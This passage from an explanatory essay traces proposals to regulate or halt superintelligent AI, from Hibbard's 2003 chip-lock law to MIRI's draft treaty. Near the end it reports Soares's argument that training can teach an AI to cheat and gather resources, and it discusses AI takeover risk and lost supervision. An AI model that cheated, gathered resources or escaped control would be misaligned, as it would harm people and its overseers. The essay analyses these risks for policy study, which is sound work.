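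Under the less strict version, the government would also license outside projects. Inspectors would work inside each design team, and the designers would have to convince them that the system complied. The academies would oversee these reviews too.

Hibbard proposed to find illegal projects through their chips and the people working on them. Anyone can buy chips, but few companies have the factories to make them. The computer industry was then discussing a scheme called TCPA, which would build copyright protection into every chip. Hibbard opposed it but thought a similar mechanism could enforce his law. Any chip faster than *N*/*M*, where *M* is 1,000 or 10,000, would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on one tightly connected problem, and would shut down unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. The government could also restrict sales of such chips to certified computing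 centres.

An ambitious AI project needs many experts, and some of them will reveal it. Police could bribe informers or exploit feuds, as they do with other outlaws. Treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above *N*, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspections.

Some Singularitarians feared that rules would slow the honest projects and let a dishonest one win. Hibbard replied that a secret project has the bigger handicap, because it must hide its computers, staff and network connections. He added that the government could outspend it, citing an American defence budget of $400 billion a year and worldwide spending on information technology of $3 trillion, and could imagine a federal safe-AI project on that scale. His reply is reasonable if building AI takes enormous resources, but if a small group with a clever idea can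 do it, hiding is much easier.

He acknowledged that "wild cards" could upset the plan. A new technology such as quantum computing might let anyone with $100 million build devices capable of 10³⁰ operations per second. A project might reach human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second. Or Saddam Hussein, whom American-led forces had overthrown the month before, might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire some AI designers in remote Kazakhstan.

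The chip controls would miss a cluster of the consoles. A PlayStation 2 performed about six billion operations per second, far too few for its chips to need the lock. A million of them would reach about 6 × 10¹⁵, six times *N*. The cluster would be illegal, but none of its chips would shut down, so the police would have to find it by other means. A larger *M* would force someone breaking the law to collect more unlocked chips, but it would also put locks in more of everybody else's computers.

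Hibbard called countries without such rules "a disturbing problem". He hoped that dictatorships would keep disappearing, that democracies would learn to cooperate, and that the richer democracies would reach a safe Singularity first, but these hopes are too weak a basis for an enforcement plan.

The strict version is also hard to reconcile with his starting premise. He had warned that governments would build AIs to pursue political and military power, yet he proposed giving one government a monopoly. His safeguard was a public movement, like the consumer and environmental movements, strong enough to control that government. He also thought people should consent to a change this large.

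Others on the list had little faith in the public. Samantha Atkins wrote that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard answered that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. Voters' ignorance matters less to Hibbard's scheme than Atkins supposed, since experts would review the designs and voters would mainly have to insist on the review. But Yudkowsky's criticism would also apply to experts who approved a fatal design with great confidence.

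### From operations per second to total operations

To show what an AI project would look like, Hibbard linked to a computing facility that ran at 4 × 10¹³ operations per second. That was about the peak speed of Japan's Earth Simulator, then the world's fastest supercomputer. His limit of 10¹⁵ was 25 times higher, so it would have affected nobody in 2003.

A single chip now reaches the draft law's threshold. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision commonly used to train AI, and newer chips are faster. Hibbard had read predictions that chip technology would reach its limit at about 10¹², which he thought was plenty for home use. With *M* at 1,000, that was also the speed above which a chip would need a lock. A law intended for a handful of giant facilities would now apply to a student with one AI chip. It would also require locks in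 games consoles such as the PlayStation 5, which runs at about 10¹³, or take them off open sale.

Hibbard chose *N* as a rough estimate of the speed at which a machine might greatly exceed human intelligence, so although a regulator could raise it as chips improved, faster chips are no reason to do so. But speed alone doesn't make a machine intelligent, and even a chip as fast as an H100 can do nothing intelligent without software.

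Today's AI systems get much of their ability from training, in which a program adjusts billions of internal numbers while it works through vast amounts of data. More training computation has generally produced more capable systems. Lawmakers who want a rough sign of how capable a system may be therefore count the total operations used to train it, which is speed multiplied by time. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At Hibbard's 10¹⁵ per second, that would take

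10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years.

A company with 10,000 such chips could do it in under 12 days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed. A company with 1,000 chips would need ten times as long but could end up with much the same model. Unlike a limit on speed, a limit on total computation treats the two companies alike and doesn't affect the student. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a total of 10²⁶ operations, which would take one chip running at Hibbard's limit about 3,170 years.

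Speed is still useful for finding where large-scale training can happen. President Biden's executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required reports on computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second, 100,000 times Hibbard's limit. A cluster that fast could pass the European threshold in 28 hours.

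Counting total training computation also has weaknesses. A better training method can produce the same ability with less computation, which is the same problem as Hibbard's wild card about 10¹¹. The total also leaves out the computation a system uses after training, when it may spend a long time on a single problem. Hibbard's rule would cover a machine in use as long as it kept learning.

Above the threshold, the European and Californian laws also differ from his draft. They require developers to do things such as assess risks and report serious incidents, but they don't prescribe an AI's goals, where a mistake would be much harder to survive than one in a reporting rule.

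### The Singularity Summit of 2006

By late 2005 Yudkowsky had a newer theory, Collective Volition, in which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Hibbard continued his political argument in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005). He found the theory clearer than the old guidelines but complained that it still discounted politics before the Singularity.

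The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford on 13 May 2006. Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to the Extropian list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. The release listed thirteen speakers, including Kurzweil, More, Bostrom, Thiel and Yudkowsky, and nine questions for them to discuss. None of the questions mentioned laws or governments.

Three days before the Singularity Summit, Hibbard complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006) that no speaker seemed likely to advocate government regulation of intelligent machines. The environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted to prohibit the new technologies altogether. Kurzweil favoured regulating biotechnology and nanotechnology but was pessimistic about AI. Hibbard thought Bostrom might support regulation but knew of nothing he had written in favour of regulating AI. Hibbard called James Hughes the obvious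 choice and was puzzled that the organisers had left him out.

Someone suggested that Hibbard send in questions instead. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments had time to react. If not, he wanted to know how anyone would enforce its design without government action. It was a good question because Yudkowsky's 2001 plan didn't address what to do if a careless rival finished first.

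Hughes replied to the complaint the same day on the Extropian list. He "strongly" agreed that discussions of superintelligence had given regulation too little attention, and named another possible speaker, Gary Marchant, who had written about global regulation of genetics and nanotechnology. He also repeated his 2002 argument that moderate rules could prevent a complete ban, this time applying it to hostile or runaway AI.

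Hughes spoke at the next Summit, in September 2007, where he warned the audience that he might sound a little like Darth Vader. His talk, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), went further than his plan for global surveillance and came close to Hibbard's draft. He suggested licences for software as dangerous as a car, and said that perhaps only governments should own a superintelligence above a certain level, as with nuclear weapons.

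## The case for steering the order of technologies

Hibbard and Hughes wanted laws about AI itself, while Nick Bostrom treated AI as one of several dangerous technologies and asked which should be developed first. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he agreed with More that nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least if making it doesn't require rare materials or large factories. But he didn't conclude that governments should leave such technologies alone.

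Like Yudkowsky, he distinguished technologies for which an imperfect ban is good enough from those that need a perfect one. A few violations of a ban on ozone-depleting chemicals do little harm, but a single violation of a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the wild could end humanity.

Bostrom thought people could still influence when technologies arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the danger from others. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying germ weapons. He considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral, but welcomed them if a "responsible" country made them, a label most countries would presumably apply to themselves.

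The Singularity Institute's selective support can only speed technologies up. Bostrom's proposal also allows slowing them down, which can be worthwhile even if the delay eventually fails. Suppose a weapon will arrive in 10 years and the defence against it in 15, and each year without the defence carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The risk over those five years is about 23%. A leaky ban that delays the weapon by three years cuts this to about 10%. More's point that bans leak therefore has less force against a ban that only has to hold temporarily, unless it delays only careful developers.

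### Superintelligence or nanotechnology first

Bostrom applied the idea to superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology, by which he meant a device that can build a wide range of objects atom by atom. He feared that destructive self-copying machines might be much easier to design than a defence against them. Like Yudkowsky, he thought superintelligence would do more to make nanotechnology safe than nanotechnology would do to make superintelligence safe, so he wanted superintelligence first. He thought it could advise on policy and would speed up nanotechnology so much that defences would soon follow the weapons. He also thought people would eventually have to face the dangers of superintelligence whatever they did.

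If *a* is the probability that superintelligence causes a catastrophe and *n* is the probability that nanotechnology does, the chance of surviving both is (1 − *a*)(1 − *n*). The order matters only if the first technology changes the risk from the second. Suppose *a* is 40%, and *n* is 20% without a superintelligence's help but 5% with it. Then the chance of survival is 57% if superintelligence comes first and 48% if nanotechnology comes first.

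The second figure is correct only if superintelligence gets no safer while people wait for it. If people used the extra years to reduce *a* to 20%, putting nanotechnology first would give a 64% chance of survival and be the better choice. Bostrom's comparison leaves out this possibility. But nanotechnology would probably make computers much faster, and in Yudkowsky's model faster computers allow less able teams to build an AI they can't control.

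Bostrom made one possible exception, for uploading, which means copying a human brain into a computer in enough detail for the mind to run there. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so someone who thinks the first superintelligence should be an uploaded person rather than an AI may want nanotechnology first.

In 2002, steering the order of technologies was an argument for developing superintelligence sooner. Ten years later, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute applied a similar idea within AI, which they called differential intellectual progress. They wanted safety research to advance faster than capabilities research, so that safe superhuman AI would come before any other kind. This version of the principle is a reason to slow much of AI research.

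### The singleton

Steering the order of technologies requires someone who can slow a technology everywhere. For nanotechnology, Bostrom imagined an international coalition that would temporarily restrict its use and monitor people thoroughly. The coalition would try to persuade countries that refused to join, then pressure them, and use force as a last resort. Bostrom argued that going ahead with nanotechnology without adequate regulation was an act of aggression, because it endangered everyone else more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He wanted the coalition to use no more force than necessary, and suggested compensating the people of the offending country.

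Bostrom's more general idea was the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a powerful AI or a set of norms with effective enforcement. In the journal version, Bostrom (2006) says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would end up under a singleton.

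Bostrom had tried the idea on the Extropian list in November 1998. The economist Robin Hanson had described a race to colonise space that wasted resources everyone could have shared, and Bostrom replied that a singleton would not allow such waste. He added that its goal could be almost anything, including leaving humans and posthumans free from coercion. Another subscriber, McCluskey, replied that this should be called "noncoercive world government". McCluskey thought the phrase sounded odd because Bostrom's desires would be hard to satisfy all at once.

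The idea of a singleton understandably alarmed libertarians. When there are many governments, people can leave a bad one, and it may lose out to its rivals. A singleton has no rivals and can put down any rebellion, so a bad one might last forever. A later forum post, *Singleton*, compares the odds of an acceptable democratic singleton with those of tyranny, but both are very hard to estimate.

Some libertarians have found Bostrom's side of the argument difficult to answer. Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, wrote that he had only recently found an argument against liberty that he couldn't easily rebut. It started from existential risk and supported "a pretty intrusive state". *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a response to Bostrom's later work, explains the worry that if political liberty promotes technological progress, and progress carries even a small chance of extinction,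 then liberty itself may be dangerous.

### When rival states would rather cooperate

A treaty covering only AI would require much less than a singleton, since states would keep their other powers. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, examined this option in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), which discussed how AI differs from nuclear weapons, the usual example of why regulation would fail. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Shulman argued that AI might be so destabilising that world leaders would cooperate more than usual.

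Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison with nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Gaps of that size could be decisive if AI started designing better AI, because a rival a few months behind might be many generations of technology behind. The leader might then be able to disarm even a nuclear power safely, which gives every state a strong reason to race.

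But states also have more to gain from an AI treaty than from a nuclear one. Deterrence limits the threat from a new nuclear power, whereas merely developing such an AI exposes every country to a fatal accident or to domination by the winner. Racing makes an accident more likely. For example, giving an AI more computing power speeds up progress, but people can then no longer supervise the AI in detail.

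To see when cooperation would hold, suppose two equally matched states value winning at 100 and either losing or a catastrophe at 0.

- If they race and the risk of catastrophe is 40%, each can expect 30.
- If they develop AI slowly together, share the benefits equally and reduce the risk to 10%, each can expect 45.
- If one secretly cheats, at the same 40% risk as in a race, it can expect 60.

Both states prefer cooperation to a race, but each would do even better by cheating. If inspectors catch a state cheating in time, the race resumes and that state can expect only 30. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the inspectors have a better than even chance of catching it. If secret development carried a 60% risk, cheating would be worth only 40, and neither state would need inspectors to deter it from cheating. A shared belief that hasty AI is very dangerous can thus replace some verification,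 but a state with a lower estimate of the risk still has a reason to cheat.

Shulman and Armstrong, like McGinnis, expected an AI treaty to be harder to verify than a nuclear one. Inspectors would have to monitor researchers and computers throughout every participating country. They would also have to find a secret project before it succeeded, because whoever ran it might then be too powerful to punish.

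Shulman suggested that early AI systems could help by analysing surveillance data. In another paper he proposed machine inspectors with unlimited access to state secrets but no ability to report anything except treaty violations. Such inspectors would help with the problem Hughes raised, that governments don't want to open their laboratories. But both sides would have to trust the inspectors' design, and the inspectors might not exist until AI was already dangerous.

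Another reason to limit what inspectors report is that revealing each side's progress could make a race more dangerous if the treaty later collapsed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, so can more information, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a clear reason to cut corners.

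Institutions outside the transhumanist movement now study these questions. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers largely about competition between the United States and China. Uppsala University's AMC Insights (2026) draws lessons for AI from arms control. It recommends prioritizing the depth of inspectors' access and an agreement's triggers, because these affect whether verification still works when states are most likely to cheat.

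### Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey

By 2014, Kaj Sotala, a researcher at MIRI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had reviewed the many proposals in a survey that MIRI first issued as a 60-page report with more than 250 references. They sorted the proposals into measures for society, ways of confining an AI, and ways of designing it to be safe, and divided the measures for society into five groups.

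| Proposal | Their judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Unreasonable | It requires confidence that AGI is remote or harmless, that early work is useless, or that human extinction wouldn't matter |
| Integrate AGIs into society through laws, markets and good values | Work on safe design first | It needs a soft takeoff, and safe AGIs to enforce the rules |
| Regulate research | Promising in the medium term | An arms race is among the worst possible outcomes, and other technologies have come under international rules |
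| Enhance people, especially by uploading | Promising as a way to buy time | AGIs would probably overtake uploaded people eventually |
| Give up AGI | Not viable | Nobody has permanently given up a comparable general-purpose technology |

Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation but were unsure what kind would work best. They counted review boards, public funding for safety research, differential progress and international surveillance as regulation. They thought the most detailed proposal was Grant Wilson's treaty, which would require states to regulate a line of research, or temporarily prohibit it, once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern".

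Sotala and Yampolskiy saw plenty of obstacles to regulating AGI. There is no clear line between AGI and narrower AI, industries would lobby, and researchers who thought the rules foolish might follow only the letter of them. Goertzel and Pitt had suggested that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made AGI seem real to the public, and that human-level AGI might then arrive before anyone could finish negotiating a treaty. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore regarded research into safe AGI as the main solution. In the long term, they had most hope for AI that learns human values.

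Sotala and Yampolskiy's case against relinquishment is weaker when the ban is temporary. McKibben had cited China's renunciation of seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's of firearms in the 1600s. They replied that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. Neither renunciation was permanent, but safety researchers might need much less time than either lasted. A temporary prohibition under Wilson's treaty counted as regulation, which Sotala and Yampolskiy supported.

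They also classed limits on computer hardware as a form of relinquishment. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued that progress in chips depended on a few expensive factories, which governments could easily regulate and nobody could build in secret. Hardware limits seem too useful to dismiss along with a permanent ban on AGI, since control over chips can also help enforce a licence, as in Hibbard's draft law.

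### Criteria for a policy on superintelligence

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) asked in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* what any good policy should achieve if superintelligence were coming this century. They wanted an answer that people with different politics could use, and they didn't propose a particular law or institution.

Bostrom and his co-authors called their method a vector field. It describes how the importance a person gives to an aim, such as economic equality, should change under the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. A socialist and a libertarian would start by giving equality different levels of importance, but both might have reason to move in the same direction. The paper groups the resulting criteria under efficiency, allocation, population and process.

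Efficiency includes making good use of the technology, preferably soon enough for people now alive to benefit. Bostrom had also raised this concern in his work on the losses caused by delay. Efficiency also includes reducing turbulence and avoiding destruction by AI. To assess how well a policy avoids such destruction, Bostrom and colleagues would look at how much effort it devoted to safety, adjusted for the quality of that effort. These criteria can conflict, since someone who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing may accept more risk to get it sooner. The method gives a direction for each criterion but no way to weigh one against another.

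Another criterion is avoiding a catastrophic failure of coordination. Superintelligence might lead to the invention of a cheap doomsday device, developers might neglect safety in a race, or countries might compete for business by removing protections for digital minds. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend strengthening international cooperation, but they also say it could make sense to prefer a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use "to stabilize the world" in an emergency. That actor might take control of the dangerous technology or monitor everyone for attempts to use it destructively.

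This is close to a singleton, and people of some political views would probably not move towards it. A libertarian might reason that superintelligence would make a bad government much harder to remove, and conclude that dividing power had become *more* important.

### Whether anyone can choose the order

Steering works only if people can tell which technologies to speed up. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave the example of better communication networks, which might help a dangerous AGI reach more machines or might make those machines harder to attack. They found the same problem with AGI itself. The lack of a safe design is a reason to wait, but improving hardware is a reason to start early, as Yudkowsky had argued.

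It is also doubtful that anyone can control the order in which technologies arrive. AI has so far advanced much further than the atom-by-atom construction that worried Bostrom in 2002, which is the order he preferred. But no government or international body arranged this, so it is little evidence of whether one could have arranged the opposite.

The best reply is that governments can steer technology without forecasting every invention. A government can know that a vaccine is safer to develop than the germ it protects against without knowing when either will arrive. Funding can also greatly change the timing. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission. Bostrom added that some things, such as peace and international cooperation, help in almost any order of events.

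This reply works less well within AI, where the same research can improve both safety and capability. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make it do what people wanted. The method later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract a huge number of customers and heavy investment, which sped up the rest of the field.

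## How the Singularity Institute came to seek an international halt

ChatGPT also helped change what the Singularity Institute asked of governments. In 2001 the institute wanted governments to leave AI alone. In January 2024 its successor, MIRI, announced that its first priority was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The change came in stages, and MIRI had lost faith in its own research a couple of years before it began to see any hope in politics.

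### From research to "Shut it Down"

The institute changed its name for an unrelated reason. In December 2012 it sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, an education company Kurzweil had co-founded, and agreed to rename itself so that people wouldn't confuse the two organizations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name the following month. On its new website, MIRI described a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

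Its researchers first worked on agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how an ideally rational machine would reason and keep its goals. In 2017 they began a second, more engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that this programme had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. They had nothing ready to replace it. A year later Yudkowsky still saw no way out through hard work alone.

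On 29 March 2023, a week after the open letter asking for a six-month pause, *TIME* published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023). He hadn't signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. His article called for shutting down all the large clusters of graphics chips used to train the most powerful systems, and for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted countries to enforce the moratorium against those outside the agreement, if necessary by bombing a data centre, and to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" in doing so. The risk was that a nuclear-armed state might retaliate for a conventional attack.

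MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for the institute's change of strategy. The staff had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, alignment being the current name for the problem of making AI Friendly. They had also become relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments, mostly because of the public reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The article was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week, the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction, and at a Senate forum the majority leader asked attendees for their probabilities of doom. The new systems had also impressed some at MIRI more than they expected. In a poll of most of its researchers that autumn, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

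MIRI thought efforts to secure an international halt were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan was even less likely to. Its change of policy is therefore better evidence of how badly it thought its research was going than of whether a halt can work.

MIRI's demand became blunter during 2024. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, gave the objective as "Shut it Down", meaning that major powers should stop frontier AI development everywhere. In December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier research. *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's standing account of its position, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, and says MIRI's staff would be moderately surprised if such AI were still twenty years away.

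Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at campaigning. She expected little regulation over the next few years, and thought that evidence aimed at government scientists and the companies' decision makers would achieve more in that time than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to the public anyway, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone, whoever built it, so no country would gain by winning the race and all have the same interest in stopping. Yudkowsky and Soares want international monitors to watch all large collections of AI chips, and suggest a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also make it illegal to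 publish research on more powerful and efficient AI techniques.

In an August 2026 interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares compared the title to a warning that everyone will die if the bus goes over a cliff. A tree might catch the bus, he said, but the sensible thing is to stop before arguing about the odds. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*, he said in October 2026 that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade was above 50%. He wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose systems and would rather researchers worked on narrower ones, for cancer research or safer self-driving cars.

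MIRI is no longer alone in seeking a halt. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a British MP introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in September 2026 and that two American legislators had announced another.

### What the draft agreement would ban

Four members of MIRI's technical governance team have drafted the demand as a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text and a commentary. The team describes its figures as best guesses. The main limits are on the total number of operations a developer uses in training.

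- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must report the run in advance, open the code and data to inspection, and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must agree in writing before it starts.
- Below 10²², nobody needs permission.
- A model that existed before the agreement may not receive more than 10²³ operations of further training.

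The ban's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the European Union's law and a hundredth of the one in California's, and those laws only give developers extra duties. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so training a comparable model from scratch would be illegal without an exemption. Between 50 and 100 models were already over the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using them, partly because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

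A second limit, on hardware, would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. This threshold is about 16 times the speed at which Hibbard's 2003 draft law applied. At a realistic rate of use, 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Larger clusters could break the ban much sooner, and the timetable for registering them roughly follows how long each size would take to do so.

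| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | When authorities should have registered it | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Likely to be challenging |

The bottom rows are the weak point. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to register everything above the limit, but the timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters. The commentary estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A single data centre with that many chips would use as much electricity as a small city, and satellites could detect its power lines. The same chips spread across a thousand rooms would be much harder to find. The draft therefore bans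 research into training methods that could make scattered chips work together.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. Monitors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and inspectors would have to certify the destruction of broken ones.

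Inspectors inside the facilities would need to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one, since running existing models would remain legal. They could use tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity, heat and network traffic, and rerun a declared job to see whether it matched the owner's description. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so slower cables could prevent it. If inspectors still couldn't tell, the chips would have to be switched off. Tamper-resistant controls built into the chips might eventually replace many inspections, but Scher and colleagues expect the controls to take two to five years to develop.

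The limits on training would not last without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² a little over four years from now. Sixteen chips could then train it in a week without breaking any rule. The agreement would therefore restrict research on better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, while allowing research on specific uses such as drug discovery.

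Research is much harder to police than a data centre. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and developing a new approach might take only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such small projects might escape detection.

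### States that break the rules or refuse to join

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council on which each has a veto. If either suspected a secret project, it could ask for a challenge inspection, which the council would have to approve unanimously. The country concerned would then have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies, its satellites and whistleblowers, whom members would protect from retaliation and offer asylum. It might reasonably treat the veto as a sign of cheating, but it would still not know what was at the site.

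States that refuse to join would generally lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and would need special approval to buy other advanced chips. If a state pursued superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its facilities. They would have to explain each attack publicly and stop once the danger had ended, and they could not use an attack to change a government or take territory. In 2002, Bostrom had suggested the same progression from pressure to force against countries that refused to restrict nanotechnology.

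A member could leave with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Afterwards, the others could still attack it if it tried to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that such terms are hard to enforce. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and sanctions did not stop it from building nuclear weapons.

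### The objections of 2001 today

Yudkowsky once objected to most of this. The last column of the table infers MIRI's verdicts from the arguments in Scher and colleagues' draft, because they did not write it as a reply to *Creating Friendly AI*.

| Objection in 2001 | MIRI's position now | Status |
|---|---|---|
| There is no united "we" that could give AI up | The United States and China could lead a halt, and draw in or restrain the rest | Considers it answered, though it admits that the political will is missing |
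| Chips keep improving, so a ban gets weaker until a lone hacker can build AI | Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which governments can trace; research limits would keep it that way | Considers it answered if governments act soon |
| No court could verify that an AI is Friendly | Inspectors need only check chips and the size of training runs | Considers it answered for training, less so for research |
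| A ban leaves AI to careless developers in other places | True of a halt in one country, so enforcement must be global | Accepts the remaining risk of secret projects as a cost |
| A ban would end open discussion of how to build AI safely | Alignment work should continue, but some AI research must become secret or illegal | Accepts part of it as a cost |
| Friendly AI should come before nanotechnology, to help control it | Superintelligence might itself create dangerous nanotechnology | No longer discusses the order |

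The objection about verification largely no longer applies, because MIRI is now asking for a different kind of law. Inspectors can check compliance by counting chips and do not have to judge an AI's goals.

Chips got faster, as Yudkowsky expected, but the leading companies used them to train much larger systems, so most people still cannot build the most advanced ones. The unanimous halt that he dismissed in 2008 is more plausible if only a few organisations could break it.

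The first row is the least secure. According to Scher and colleagues, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't make others comply, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Exame reports Soares's view that a deal between the two would be enough to stop any other country from going ahead alone. That would require both to be willing to police everyone else, including their allies.

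### Critics and MIRI's replies

People who shared much of Yudkowsky's concern reacted immediately to the threat of force. A commenter on a forum copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* objected that a prominent member of the community was asking governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. The commenter saw this as the naive utilitarianism the community claimed to reject, in which a large enough benefit on paper justifies doing something that sounds crazy.

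Scher and colleagues reply that the threat of force would deter cheating, and that stating it openly lets the treaty limit it. They point to the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The draft asks its members not to treat a legitimate strike as a provocation, but the most likely target is a state that never signed. The plan therefore carries a real risk of war. Whether that risk is justified depends on how likely catastrophe is without the plan, and the two sides disagree about that more than about anything in the treaty. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, puts the chance of AI ending humanity at zero.

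Some people who take the danger seriously think a long halt would be unnecessary. OpenAI's former Superalignment team hoped to have AI systems do the alignment research, and this is still a major aim of Anthropic's alignment scientists. If machines could do decades of that work in a year, a short pause at the right moment might be enough. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if companies were far more careful than they are now. They mainly worry that any AI able to solve the problem may already be dangerous. The companies would also need a way to recognise wrong answers from a system they didn't yet trust. MIRI would consider even a plan with a fair chance of success a reckless gamble, because a failure could not be undone.

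Goertzel, the institute's former director of research, still opposes a halt because he expects people to learn to make AGI safe as they build it. Soares answers that training teaches an AI whatever helps it to solve problems, which can include cheating and gathering resources. He thinks today's systems are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how systems that could succeed would act.

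This reply creates a problem for MIRI's own plan. The draft suggests that the halt might end once alignment researchers had built a record of success over several years and agreed on methods that worked. During the halt, they would have to build that record mostly on systems no more powerful than today's. If lessons from weak systems don't carry over to strong ones, as Soares argues against Goertzel, the record wouldn't show that it was safe to resume development.

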